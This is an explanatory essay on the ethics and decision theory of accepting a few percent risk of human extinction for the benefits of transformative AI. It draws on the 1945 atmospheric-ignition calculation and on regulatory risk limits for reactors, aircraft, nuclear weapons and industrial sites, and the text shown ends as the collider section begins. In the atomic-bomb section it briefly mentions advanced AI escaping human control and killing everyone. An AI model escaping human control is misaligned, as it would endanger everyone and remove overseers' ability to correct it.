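# Accepting a few percent risk of human extinction for the benefits of transformative AI

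## What it means to accept a chance of extinction for a benefit

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and daily life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, a more extreme possibility, would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people who build or study advanced AI think humanity should build it despite what they see as a chance of a few percent or more that it ends in catastrophe, which could include the death of every human. They hope for benefits such as cures for most diseases, much slower ageing and an economy many times richer than today's.

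The judgment can be simplified to one gamble, with a 5% chance that everyone dies and a 95% chance that the people now alive get far longer and richer lives than they would otherwise have had. Whether it makes sense to take the gamble depends partly on facts about AI and partly on questions about value that economists and philosophers were debating long before anyone worried about AI.

### Estimate, cutoff and action

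People in this debate quote probabilities that mean different things. A risk estimate, often called p(doom), is how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. A cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which that person would still think going ahead with transformative AI is no worse than not going ahead. People can go ahead when their estimate is below their cutoff, when it is above their cutoff, or when they have never thought about a cutoff.

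In 2023, some readers mistook the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's limit on acceptable risk for a forecast. Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, had written that his "Faust parameter" could go up to 0.02, meaning that he might run a 2% risk of existential catastrophe if humanity got its deepest questions answered in return. He gave his forecast separately in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, estimating a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. The two figures are easier to confuse because they are the same. He gave a similar or higher chance that the race would play a central role in saving humanity, and on balance he favoured proceeding, with extreme caution.

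The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström adopted the term "Faust parameter". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) declines to name his own but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages, so he wants the AI companies to stop. Aaronson would proceed and Häggström would not, but that alone doesn't show whether they disagree about how large the risk is or about how much risk is tolerable.

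An estimate of extinction risk does not determine how much risk is acceptable. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). We can't infer from that estimate the highest risk he would accept. Some people think the estimate is enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and the title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* expresses their view. Read literally, the title sets the cutoff at zero, which nobody can live by because, as Häggström points out, even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. The sensible version of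 the view sets a very low cutoff instead, but its proponents still have to specify the number.

Stated acceptance means saying openly that a given risk of catastrophe is worth taking, as Aaronson did. Implied acceptance means going ahead with an estimate of the risk in mind, but without saying that the risk is worth taking. Implied acceptance is harder to interpret because a developer who expects rivals to build the same system anyway may believe that stopping would barely change the total risk, and may go ahead while thinking that the world is taking far too much of it.

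### The decision rule

The simplest way to get a cutoff is to compare averages. Let A be the value of the world without the technology and B its value if the technology succeeds, and count extinction as zero. Going ahead yields B with probability 1 − p and zero with probability p, so on average it is worth (1 − p)B. Holding back is worth A. The rule is then to go ahead if

(1 − p)B > A,

which is the same as p < 1 − A/B. The cutoff is 1 − A/B.

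| Probability of extinction | What success must be worth, as a multiple of the status quo |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 5% | 1.053 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |

A 5% risk of extinction passes an expected-value test once success is worth about 5.3% more than the status quo, and a 50% risk passes once success is worth twice as much. This bar is low, which explains how the highest acceptable risk can come out very large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, measuring value in years of life, gets 97% in the simplest case of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). The economist Charles Jones, measuring value in well-being from income, gets cutoffs ranging from one in three down to zero in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

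The rule can also be strict when the benefit is small. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. For passengers with 40 years left to live, five minutes is about one four-millionth of what they stand to lose, so the highest risk they should accept is about one in four million. A 1% risk is far higher, so they should refuse, which is obvious even without the calculation.

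"5.3% more than the status quo" means 5.3% of A, the full difference in value between extinction, which counts as zero, and life as it is. It does not mean 5.3% more income. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. On his figures, people would need a permanent rise in consumption of roughly 37% to 46% to make up for a 5% risk, if consumption were all they gained. That is well within what optimists expect from AI, but much more than one strong year of growth.

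A cutoff also limits the total risk from a course of action, and Häggström warns against applying it separately to each new model. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases.

### The same gamble as a count of deaths

The United Nations projection in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a mid-2026 population of 8.3 billion. A 5% chance of extinction therefore means 415 million expected deaths, which is the number of people who would die in the bad outcome multiplied by its probability. A bet that needed only a 5.3% improvement to pay off sounds like one of the worst ever proposed when it is described by its expected deaths.

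The percentage and the death toll come from the same calculation, but the percentage is the net result per person, while the death toll is only the loss, added up over the whole population. At the break-even point, each survivor gains about 5.3% of the value of a life, and a 95% chance of that gain for 8.3 billion people is equivalent to 415 million lives. Population size multiplies the loss and the gain equally, so it cancels out of Jones's simple model.

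Calling the figure of 415 million expected deaths a trick would be too quick, though. Offsetting those deaths against improvements in billions of other lives requires believing that benefits to some people can make up for the deaths of others, and many people don't believe that without limit. Häggström observes that even a one-in-a-million risk comes to 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He doesn't treat this as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute the method of multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. But that reservation mostly doesn't apply to a one-in-twenty risk, which is an ordinary probability of the sort surgeons and insurers deal with.

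The multiplication can also support an argument for safety work. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it to show that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% saves more than eight million expected lives. Pricing extinction in dollars, by contrast, makes the loss look small. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner priced it, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion, as Rendall recounts in a paper on population ethics. Five percent of that is $30 trillion, which a few decades of fast growth might well cover. But $600 trillion is only about $72,000 for each person alive today, and Jones values a *single year* of an American life at around $250,000.

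### What goes into A and B

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) reviewed methods for deciding such questions in a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* concluded that no single all-purpose number expresses acceptable risk for a society, and that the way people define the problem often controls the answer. The rule above is an example, because nearly all the disagreement is about what to put into A and B rather than about the algebra.

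On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now count in deciding whether to accept the risk. On an impersonal view, people who would exist in the future count too. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a greater difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. He believed the difference between the last two is much greater, because the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old.

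He seems to have been right about most people. When researchers gave a group of British adults a version with 80% and 100% killed, fewer than a quarter judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the greater one, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society.

On the impersonal view, A becomes enormous, because a humanity that holds back for now keeps almost all of its future, including the option of building the technology later. A/B is then close to 1 and the cutoff is close to zero. Two decades before his paper on timing, Bostrom (2003) calculated in *Astronomical Waste* that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the same paper, he gave speed much more weight on the person-affecting view, since people now alive die while they wait. In the later paper he adopts the person-affecting view and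 leaves the impersonal one for another occasion, so its very high cutoffs don't contradict the earlier result. Häggström is sympathetic to counting future people but has come to think the argument doesn't need them, because the possibility that AI will kill everyone now living within a few years is reason enough for caution.

**Diminishing marginal utility.** Each further unit of income or life may add less well-being than the one before. Jones, a fellow at the Stanford institute SIEPR, says in its article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* that another $1,000 matters a great deal to a poor person but less to a rich one. How much richer people would have to become to justify a risk depends on how fast this value falls. A 50% risk of extinction requires success to be worth twice the status quo. Jones considers two rates of decline. If every doubling of income adds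 the same amount of well-being, which is the slower decline, consumption would have to rise about 400-fold. Under the faster decline, well-being can never rise more than a sixth above its present level in the United States, so no amount of wealth would be enough.

That ceiling doesn't apply to extra years of life, which are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as the risk of death. Each added year may also be worth less than the one before, but the decline is slower. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though the expected number of years is the same whether or not they take the bet.

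A discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits count for less than present ones. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of one lived today. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 1.4 times a life of 40 years, rather than 35 times without discounting, and the cutoff for acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 30%. In Jones's simple model the rate makes no difference, because the gains and the losses both start at once. Bostrom points out that discounting can even favour haste, because if life after success would be much better from the first day, impatient people have a reason to want that day sooner.

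The status quo isn't safe either. Bostrom notes that around 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, ordinary mortality takes 415 million lives in a little under seven years. (The comparison makes the gamble look somewhat better than it is, because most of those deaths come late in life, while extinction would also kill children.) In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, calls the case for speed that Bostrom builds on such considerations "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

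How much risk is acceptable in building superintelligence now depends heavily on whether the alternative is building it later or never. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) assumes that superintelligence, if it works, protects humanity from every other threat. If those threats carry a constant yearly risk of extinction, never building it means certain extinction eventually, so any gamble with some chance of survival is better. If it can be built later, the same assumption about its benefits can imply a much lower acceptable risk. Suppose the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year and all other threats carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. The acceptable risk is then about 1%, because above that level another year's delay removes more risk from AI than the 0.1% it adds from other threats.

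A 5% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random 5% of humanity both amount to 415 million expected deaths. Each person's chance of dying is also the same, so someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer either. Many people would still feel that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths in it, since the other disaster leaves survivors to mourn and rebuild. Parfit adds that extinction would end the sciences, the arts and moral progress, a loss that matters even to people who see little value in the mere sum of happiness.

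The rule can accommodate this if extinction counts as a loss of size L instead of as zero, which changes the cutoff to (B − A)/(B + L). If success is worth twice as much as the status quo, and L is ten times the value of the status quo, the cutoff falls from 50% to about 8%. If A and B already include the value of future generations, including it in L as well would count it twice.

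## The 1945 calculation of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, is the best-known case of people weighing a technology against a chance that it would kill everyone. In 1942 some of its physicists asked whether a bomb could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the planet, and in July 1945 the project tested one. People retell this in two ways in debates about AI, and both get the calculation wrong. Some describe a reckless gamble in which the physicists weren't sure and went ahead anyway, while others describe a model of care in which the scientists set a limit on the risk and then checked that they were under it.

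### From Teller's question to the test

The question came up in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a much larger weapon, in which an atomic bomb would heat deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) until its nuclei fused. Teller asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. In an interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, recalled that Oppenheimer thought this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, the Nobel laureate who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago.

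Oppenheimer and Compton talked at Compton's holiday house in Michigan. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the visit to July 1943, but *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates it to the summer of 1942. The earlier date is more likely because it agrees with Bethe's memory that Oppenheimer had not yet taken charge of Los Alamos.

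Bethe worked on the problem and found fusion of atmospheric nitrogen "incredibly unlikely". By his account, he quickly convinced Teller, and convinced Oppenheimer when he returned from Michigan. Later, at Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who did a more thorough calculation. Bethe said that Compton saw neither man's work and kept worrying.

Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and emerging technology, has said that physicists did not show that ignition was impossible until after the test, and that Enrico Fermi, by one account, had put the chance as high as 10%. The claim about timing is probably based on a misread date. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin issued the full written calculation, report LA-602, in August 1946, thirteen months after the test. But Bethe said that both his own estimate and Konopinski's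 work came before the test, and there are references to an unpublished 1943 report on ignition by Konopinski and Teller. Teller also wrote to Fermi in October 1945 about the conclusions the physicists had held when they tested the first bomb. So they had done calculations beforehand, though it isn't clear how closely these matched the 1946 argument.

The 10% figure is harder to believe. Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and reportedly on whether it would then destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension, and said Fermi never thought the atmosphere could ignite.

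The Trinity test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. James Conant, a senior administrator of American wartime science, had expected a quick flash. When the light filled the sky and lasted for seconds, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited. Bethe said the idea never crossed his mind that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

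### Why the air does not ignite

Ignition here means a chain of nuclear fusion reactions, not chemical burning, and the argument against it compares two rates.

A nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air until the electrons come off the atoms. The nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed or, more rarely, get through the electrical barrier by quantum tunneling. The reaction that most worried the physicists fuses two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus, called an alpha particle. It releases about 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times the energy a chemical reaction releases per atom. The fragments then strike other nuclei and heat them, which could lead to more fusion.

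The electrons also get hot, and the hot region loses energy through them. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, an effect called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry their energy out of the hot region. Fusion can spread only if it adds energy to the air faster than radiation removes it.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worked out both rates for each temperature T and called their ratio the safety factor:

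S(T) = energy lost to radiation per second ÷ energy released by fusion per second.

Ignition requires S to fall below 1 at some temperature that a bomb can produce.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei fused every time they touched and that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV. Even on these assumptions, S fell only to about 1.6 as the temperature rose, which meant the air would still lose energy 60% faster than it gained it. S reached that minimum just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

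A factor of 1.6 is a small margin for a disaster of this size, and *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* calls the decline disquieting. But the bomb would also have to heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature. An alpha particle travels about 57 metres through air before giving up its energy, so a smaller hot region would lose its heat to the cold air around it. Heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and the paper estimates that at most 1% would. The Trinity bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram, which was too little by a factor of around a hundred million.

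If someone did build a bomb that big, electrons in the large volume of hot air would also lose energy to light through Compton scattering. The paper concluded that this loss would make a chain reaction impossible.

They were less sure at the end of the report. They could not rule out the reaction sustaining itself in some less simple way, though they thought this unlikely. They also warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide, because of the ground shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

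Wiescher and Langanke also say that, without measurements, nobody could have ruled out ignition in 1945. That seems too strong if the wartime argument resembled the one in LA-602. The missing measurements concerned how often colliding nuclei fuse, and LA-602 already assumed that they always do. Igniting the atmosphere would have required the true rate to be even higher, and the bomb to heat far more air, to a far higher temperature, than anyone thought possible.

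Physicists made the measurements in the 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. One of them, Alexander Zucker, then a young man, later noted that for security reasons nobody told him directly why the data were wanted. He and his colleagues found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. Trinity had the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, but by then the question mattered for hydrogen bombs, which would be up to a thousand times more powerful.

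### Three in a million

Few people outside the weapons laboratories knew about this until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement, *The American Weekly*. According to Nautilus, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance of vaporizing the world at less than three in a million. She reported that the scientists' estimate was below that limit.

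Later accounts often give a different number. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million, and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats this. The mistake makes the risk nine times smaller. It also treats the number as the calculated risk, whereas in Buck's article the calculated risk was slightly less than a limit of three in a million. The figure to use is therefore three in a million, as the highest risk Compton reportedly would accept.

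It is uncertain whether Compton said it. Nautilus points out that many of his remarks in the interview repeat his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word, and questions how much of the conversation took place. It is also hard to see which calculation could have given such a number. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy losses to energy gains, which is not a probability. Getting from a safety factor of 1.6 to a chance of three in a million would require an estimate of how likely the physics was to be wrong, and by how much, and the report contains no such estimate.

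In November 1975, H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, retold the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and called for new calculations with modern computers. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been a threshold of three in a million: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Dudley got his new calculations within weeks. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), by the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, described a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, more than seven times the yield of the largest bomb ever set off. Although his staff assumed that nitrogen fused far more easily than experiments had shown, the reactions in the air stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. In a model ocean with over 100 times the real concentration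 of deuterium, the extra energy was a few thousandths of a percent. Batzel also noted that nitrogen in stars has been at high temperatures for billions of years without any sign of unusually fast fusion.

In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood found that igniting the oceans would require a bomb yielding 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times as much deuterium as it has.

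### Testing the precedent

If three in a million was the limit, a 5% risk of extinction is about 17,000 times that limit. For someone with 40 years left to live, a three-in-a-million chance of death reduces life expectancy by about an hour, and a 5% chance reduces it by two years. With today's population, the smaller risk means about 25,000 expected deaths and the larger one 415 million.

The more natural reading of the three-in-a-million limit is that Compton treated that probability as close enough to zero and would not have run any risk he considered real. The comparison instead makes it sound as though he had decided how much risk the bomb was worth. But he also reportedly told Buck that submitting to Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity, which rejects that trade. If he had nevertheless set the limit by weighing the risk against the benefit, and only people then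 alive counted, the decision rule would imply that escaping Nazi rule was worth about one extra hour of life to someone with 40 years to live, which is absurd. The cutoff could be that low if all future generations count.

In any case, the alternative he described had disappeared by the time of the test, since Germany had surrendered in May.

The physicist Percy Bridgman, another Nobel laureate, raised a similar objection in March 1946, before a series of tests that included an underwater explosion. He wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He mainly feared a public backlash that would destroy the freedom of science if people learned that the safety argument had rested on flimsy evidence.

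A better argument for treating 1945 as a precedent for accepting risk is that the physicists knew they could be wrong. In his letter to Fermi, Teller wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, but that the risks had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. So the people who ran the test accepted some chance that their reasoning was wrong, without asking the public. Any safety calculation could be wrong, and the chance of an error can be larger than the risk being calculated. Still, the physicists had concluded that ignition would not happen. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% has concluded that it could happen, and needs a reason to go ahead anyway, which the history of the bomb doesn't provide.

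The 1945 calculation would be a more useful precedent if someone could do the same for AI. Konopinski and his colleagues had a specific mechanism to examine and could overstate the danger at each uncertain step. Other physicists could then measure the missing quantities in a laboratory without risking the catastrophe. Weaver and Wood could calculate how much deuterium the oceans would need to ignite, but no theory lets anyone take a description of an advanced AI system and derive the conditions under which it could not escape human control. Risk estimates for AI, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, are informed judgments about systems that mostly don't exist yet. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the physicist Max Tegmark had urged AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", his term for the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control.

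One part of the 1946 argument carries over to weaker AI systems. The Trinity bomb was far too small to heat the necessary volume of air, whatever the details of nitrogen fusion. A developer can similarly argue that a particular model is not capable enough to kill everyone, whatever its goals, and support this with capability tests. The argument gets weaker as models improve, and it fails for superintelligence. The theory of bombs also applied to larger bombs, and Batzel's staff could simulate a weapon far larger than any that existed. Safe behaviour by one AI model is much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, because there is no theory of what changes between them.

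The circumstances also differ. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord noted that AI is not being developed as a weapon on the brink of total war, and that companies may do much of the work that governments did in the 1940s. He hoped this would mean less of an arms race. If he is right about the circumstances, AI developers have less excuse for haste than the physicists had in 1942, when they believed German scientists might be building the same bomb.

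## Risk limits for reactors, aircraft, weapons and particle colliders

Compton's reported limit of three in a million was at most a personal rule. Governments have since published risk limits for reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and the US military has studied limits for nuclear weapons. None of these limits covers extinction, but they are the closest thing to an official view of how much risk a useful technology may impose on people who did not choose it.

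### Reactors and aircraft

Safety limits can cover different outcomes, such as a reactor core melting or people dying. In 1983 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a trial goal that an accident melting a large part of a reactor's core should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* says the commissioners dropped this number from their final policy in 1986 but kept two health goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from reactor accidents should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

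NRC staff (1997) later brought back the core damage figure, proposing 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a subsidiary objective. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, gives a companion figure of 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate. The 1986 policy had also suggested 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year for any large release. NRC staff (1998) recalled that they had studied that figure and concluded that they could not turn it into a workable guideline. It would have been stricter than the health goals it was meant to support.

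The United States has a little over 90 reactors, so an annual core damage risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor allows roughly one damaged core a century. Core damage does not necessarily cause deaths. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and nobody died as a direct result.

Under American and European certification rules for airliners, any system failure that would be catastrophic, which normally means losing the aircraft and most of the people aboard, must be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this as about one in a billion per flight hour for each such failure, and they don't allow any single fault to cause one. According to European guidance, serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems were responsible for about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own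 account, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and they divided the allowance equally among them.

A flight lasts hours, but an AI system might run all year. At the whole-aircraft limit of one catastrophe in ten million hours, an AI system running continuously would have a yearly risk of about 0.09%, which adds up to 5% in under 60 years. Anyone who wants AI to be as safe as flying should probably want a stricter limit if the accident is extinction.

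### A ceiling, and a duty below it

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three zones in its 2001 report *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE treats risks in the top zone as unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits". This zone begins at an annual risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. Below about 1 in a million a year, HSE usually requires no further reduction. In the middle zone, a company may run a risk only if it has made that risk as low as reasonably practicable.

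In the middle zone, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of major chemical sites, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned ten times the benefit as a possible upper limit on the cost. On those figures, a plant with a risk just under the ceiling might have to spend up to £16.5 million for each death it could expect to prevent.

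Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, uses the same framework. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) states that "tolerability does not mean acceptability". People put up with a tolerable risk to get some benefit, and they expect the operator to keep reducing it.

The ceiling exists because, as HSE points out, a cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on risk. For example, the decision rule that compares A with B can approve a 97% risk of extinction if B is large enough. HSE's ceiling is based instead on the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

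In practice the ceiling is not absolute. HSE allows an activity to continue above it for "exceptional reasons", such as emergency services saving lives, and accepts that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war. ONR says most of its numerical targets are policy, and that the legal duty is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. Some of the sites it regulates store hazardous material that would stay dangerous even if the operator shut everything down. The ceilings also rarely matter, because most industries are far below them. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 British workers in farming, forestry and related trades died at work, well under the limit of 1 in 1,000.

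HSE said in June 2025 that it was republishing the framework and did not intend to change its principles. In the United States, by contrast, the NRC proposed in July 2026 to abolish the rule that plants must keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement to keep radiation 'as low as is reasonably achievable'* (2026). Under the proposal, the limits would remain, but plants would no longer have to reduce radiation further. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* reports that a new licensing rule also lets reactor developers use risk measures suited to their own designs.

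### Accidental nuclear explosions

In the 1950s the US military tried to derive a limit for accidental nuclear explosions from natural disasters. A 1955 Army study listed the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years and matched each one to a nuclear explosion that would do similar damage. It inferred that since the country had survived those disasters, it could survive accidental explosions at a similar rate.

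The study itself has not surfaced, but a later military report, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957), used its numbers. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, set out the peacetime limits for the whole country:

| Size of weapon | Tolerable accidental explosions |
|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 years |
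| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 years |
| 100 to 1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 years |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 years |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 years |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 years |

The Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, falls in the fourth row. The 1957 report calculated that the limit for the smallest weapons left only a 60% chance of getting through ten years without an explosion, and considered this too low. It also called the figures debatable because they ignored public reaction. People tend to see an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would blame the "irresponsible" military and scientists for a nuclear accident.

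The report recommended a design goal of less than 1 in 10 million per weapon over its time in the stockpile. But if meeting the goal made a weapon militarily unusable, the author would allow a probability of 1 in 50,000 for all but the smaller weapons while they stood ready for use. Here, the benefit could justify a risk 200 times higher. The military published the report to stimulate ideas and did not endorse its conclusions. In 1968 the Pentagon set much stricter standards for each weapon: one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as an aircraft fire.

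Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who studies the risk of nuclear war, calculated how rare such a war would have to be to kill no more Americans per year, on average, than natural disasters do. He assumed that natural disasters kill 500 Americans a year, which makes a nuclear war killing 100 million tolerable at most once in 200,000 years. Hellman doesn't necessarily agree that natural disasters are the right standard. In a shorter account for the Federation of American Scientists, he put the actual risk at least 100 times higher than this limit.

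Hellman's version may be too lenient. The 1957 report describes the peacetime limits as about a tenth of the natural disaster rate, which would change his 200,000 years to two million. That difference could also explain a result he thought ridiculous. Working backwards from the limit for the largest weapons, he found that the Army must have expected one explosion to kill 50 million Americans. Including the factor of ten reduces that to five million.

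### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr studied how much risk people accept in practice. He compared activities such as flying, hunting, smoking and using electricity by their deaths per hour of exposure and a rough money value for their benefits. He found that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that the accepted risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about a thousand times the risk for ten times the benefit.

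Starr's third-power rule is useful to anyone who thinks the enormous benefits of AI could justify an unusually large risk. But he inferred acceptable risk from the risks people already tolerated, and people may tolerate a risk because they don't know about it or can't do anything about it. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues surveyed a group of people in Oregon, who thought many existing risks were too high.

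HSE also treats chosen and imposed risks differently, but the gap is much smaller. It allows workers, who have some choice about their jobs and are paid for them, to face ten times the risk it allows for the public. The risk of extinction from AI would be involuntary for nearly everyone, including most people who use AI, because declining to use it would not protect them.

### From 50 deaths to 8.3 billion

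HSE also regards the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the case of a group of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers decided the risk was just tolerable.

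Extending the limit to bigger accidents requires an assumption about how quickly the tolerable frequency falls as deaths rise. HSE's guidance for chemical sites made it fall in proportion, so an accident killing twice as many people must be half as frequent. Extinction would now kill 8.3 billion people, 166 million times the 50 deaths in the original limit. Under this rule, extinction would be tolerable at most once every 830 billion years (5,000 years times 166 million), which is about 60 times the age of the universe.

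Some regulators have wanted to give large accidents extra weight. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. Extending the British limit to human extinction with that exponent would allow at most one extinction every 37 trillion years on average.

If the three-in-a-million estimate attributed to Compton was right, that one morning carried as much risk as the proportional rule allows in two and a half million years. A 5% risk spread over ten years is about 0.5% a year, more than four billion times the annual limit.

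These numbers extend the rule too far. HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The proportional rule also keeps the expected number of deaths constant at one per century, since 50 deaths in 5,000 years is one in 100. That may be sensible for a single chemical works, but if the rule covered extinction, a technology that could benefit everyone on Earth would be allowed no more expected deaths than one chemical works.

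The natural risk of extinction from asteroids also exceeds the extrapolated limit. Hellman puts the chance of an extinction-level strike at about 1 in 100 million a year, about 8,300 times the limit.

Applying HSE's limit for individuals to extinction gives a very different answer. The ceiling for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, would tolerate extinction once in 10,000 years. This is surely too loose, because a limit for individuals ignores how many people die at once. Yet a 5% risk over ten years is still about 50 times the ceiling. Even someone who rightly rejects the trillion-year figure could fit a 5% risk under the ceiling only by spreading it over about five centuries.

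### Particle colliders

Particle colliders are the closest example of a technology that critics feared had a tiny chance of causing extinction and that offered mostly knowledge in return. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York prepared to collide gold nuclei in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, some people worried that the collisions might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to review the danger.

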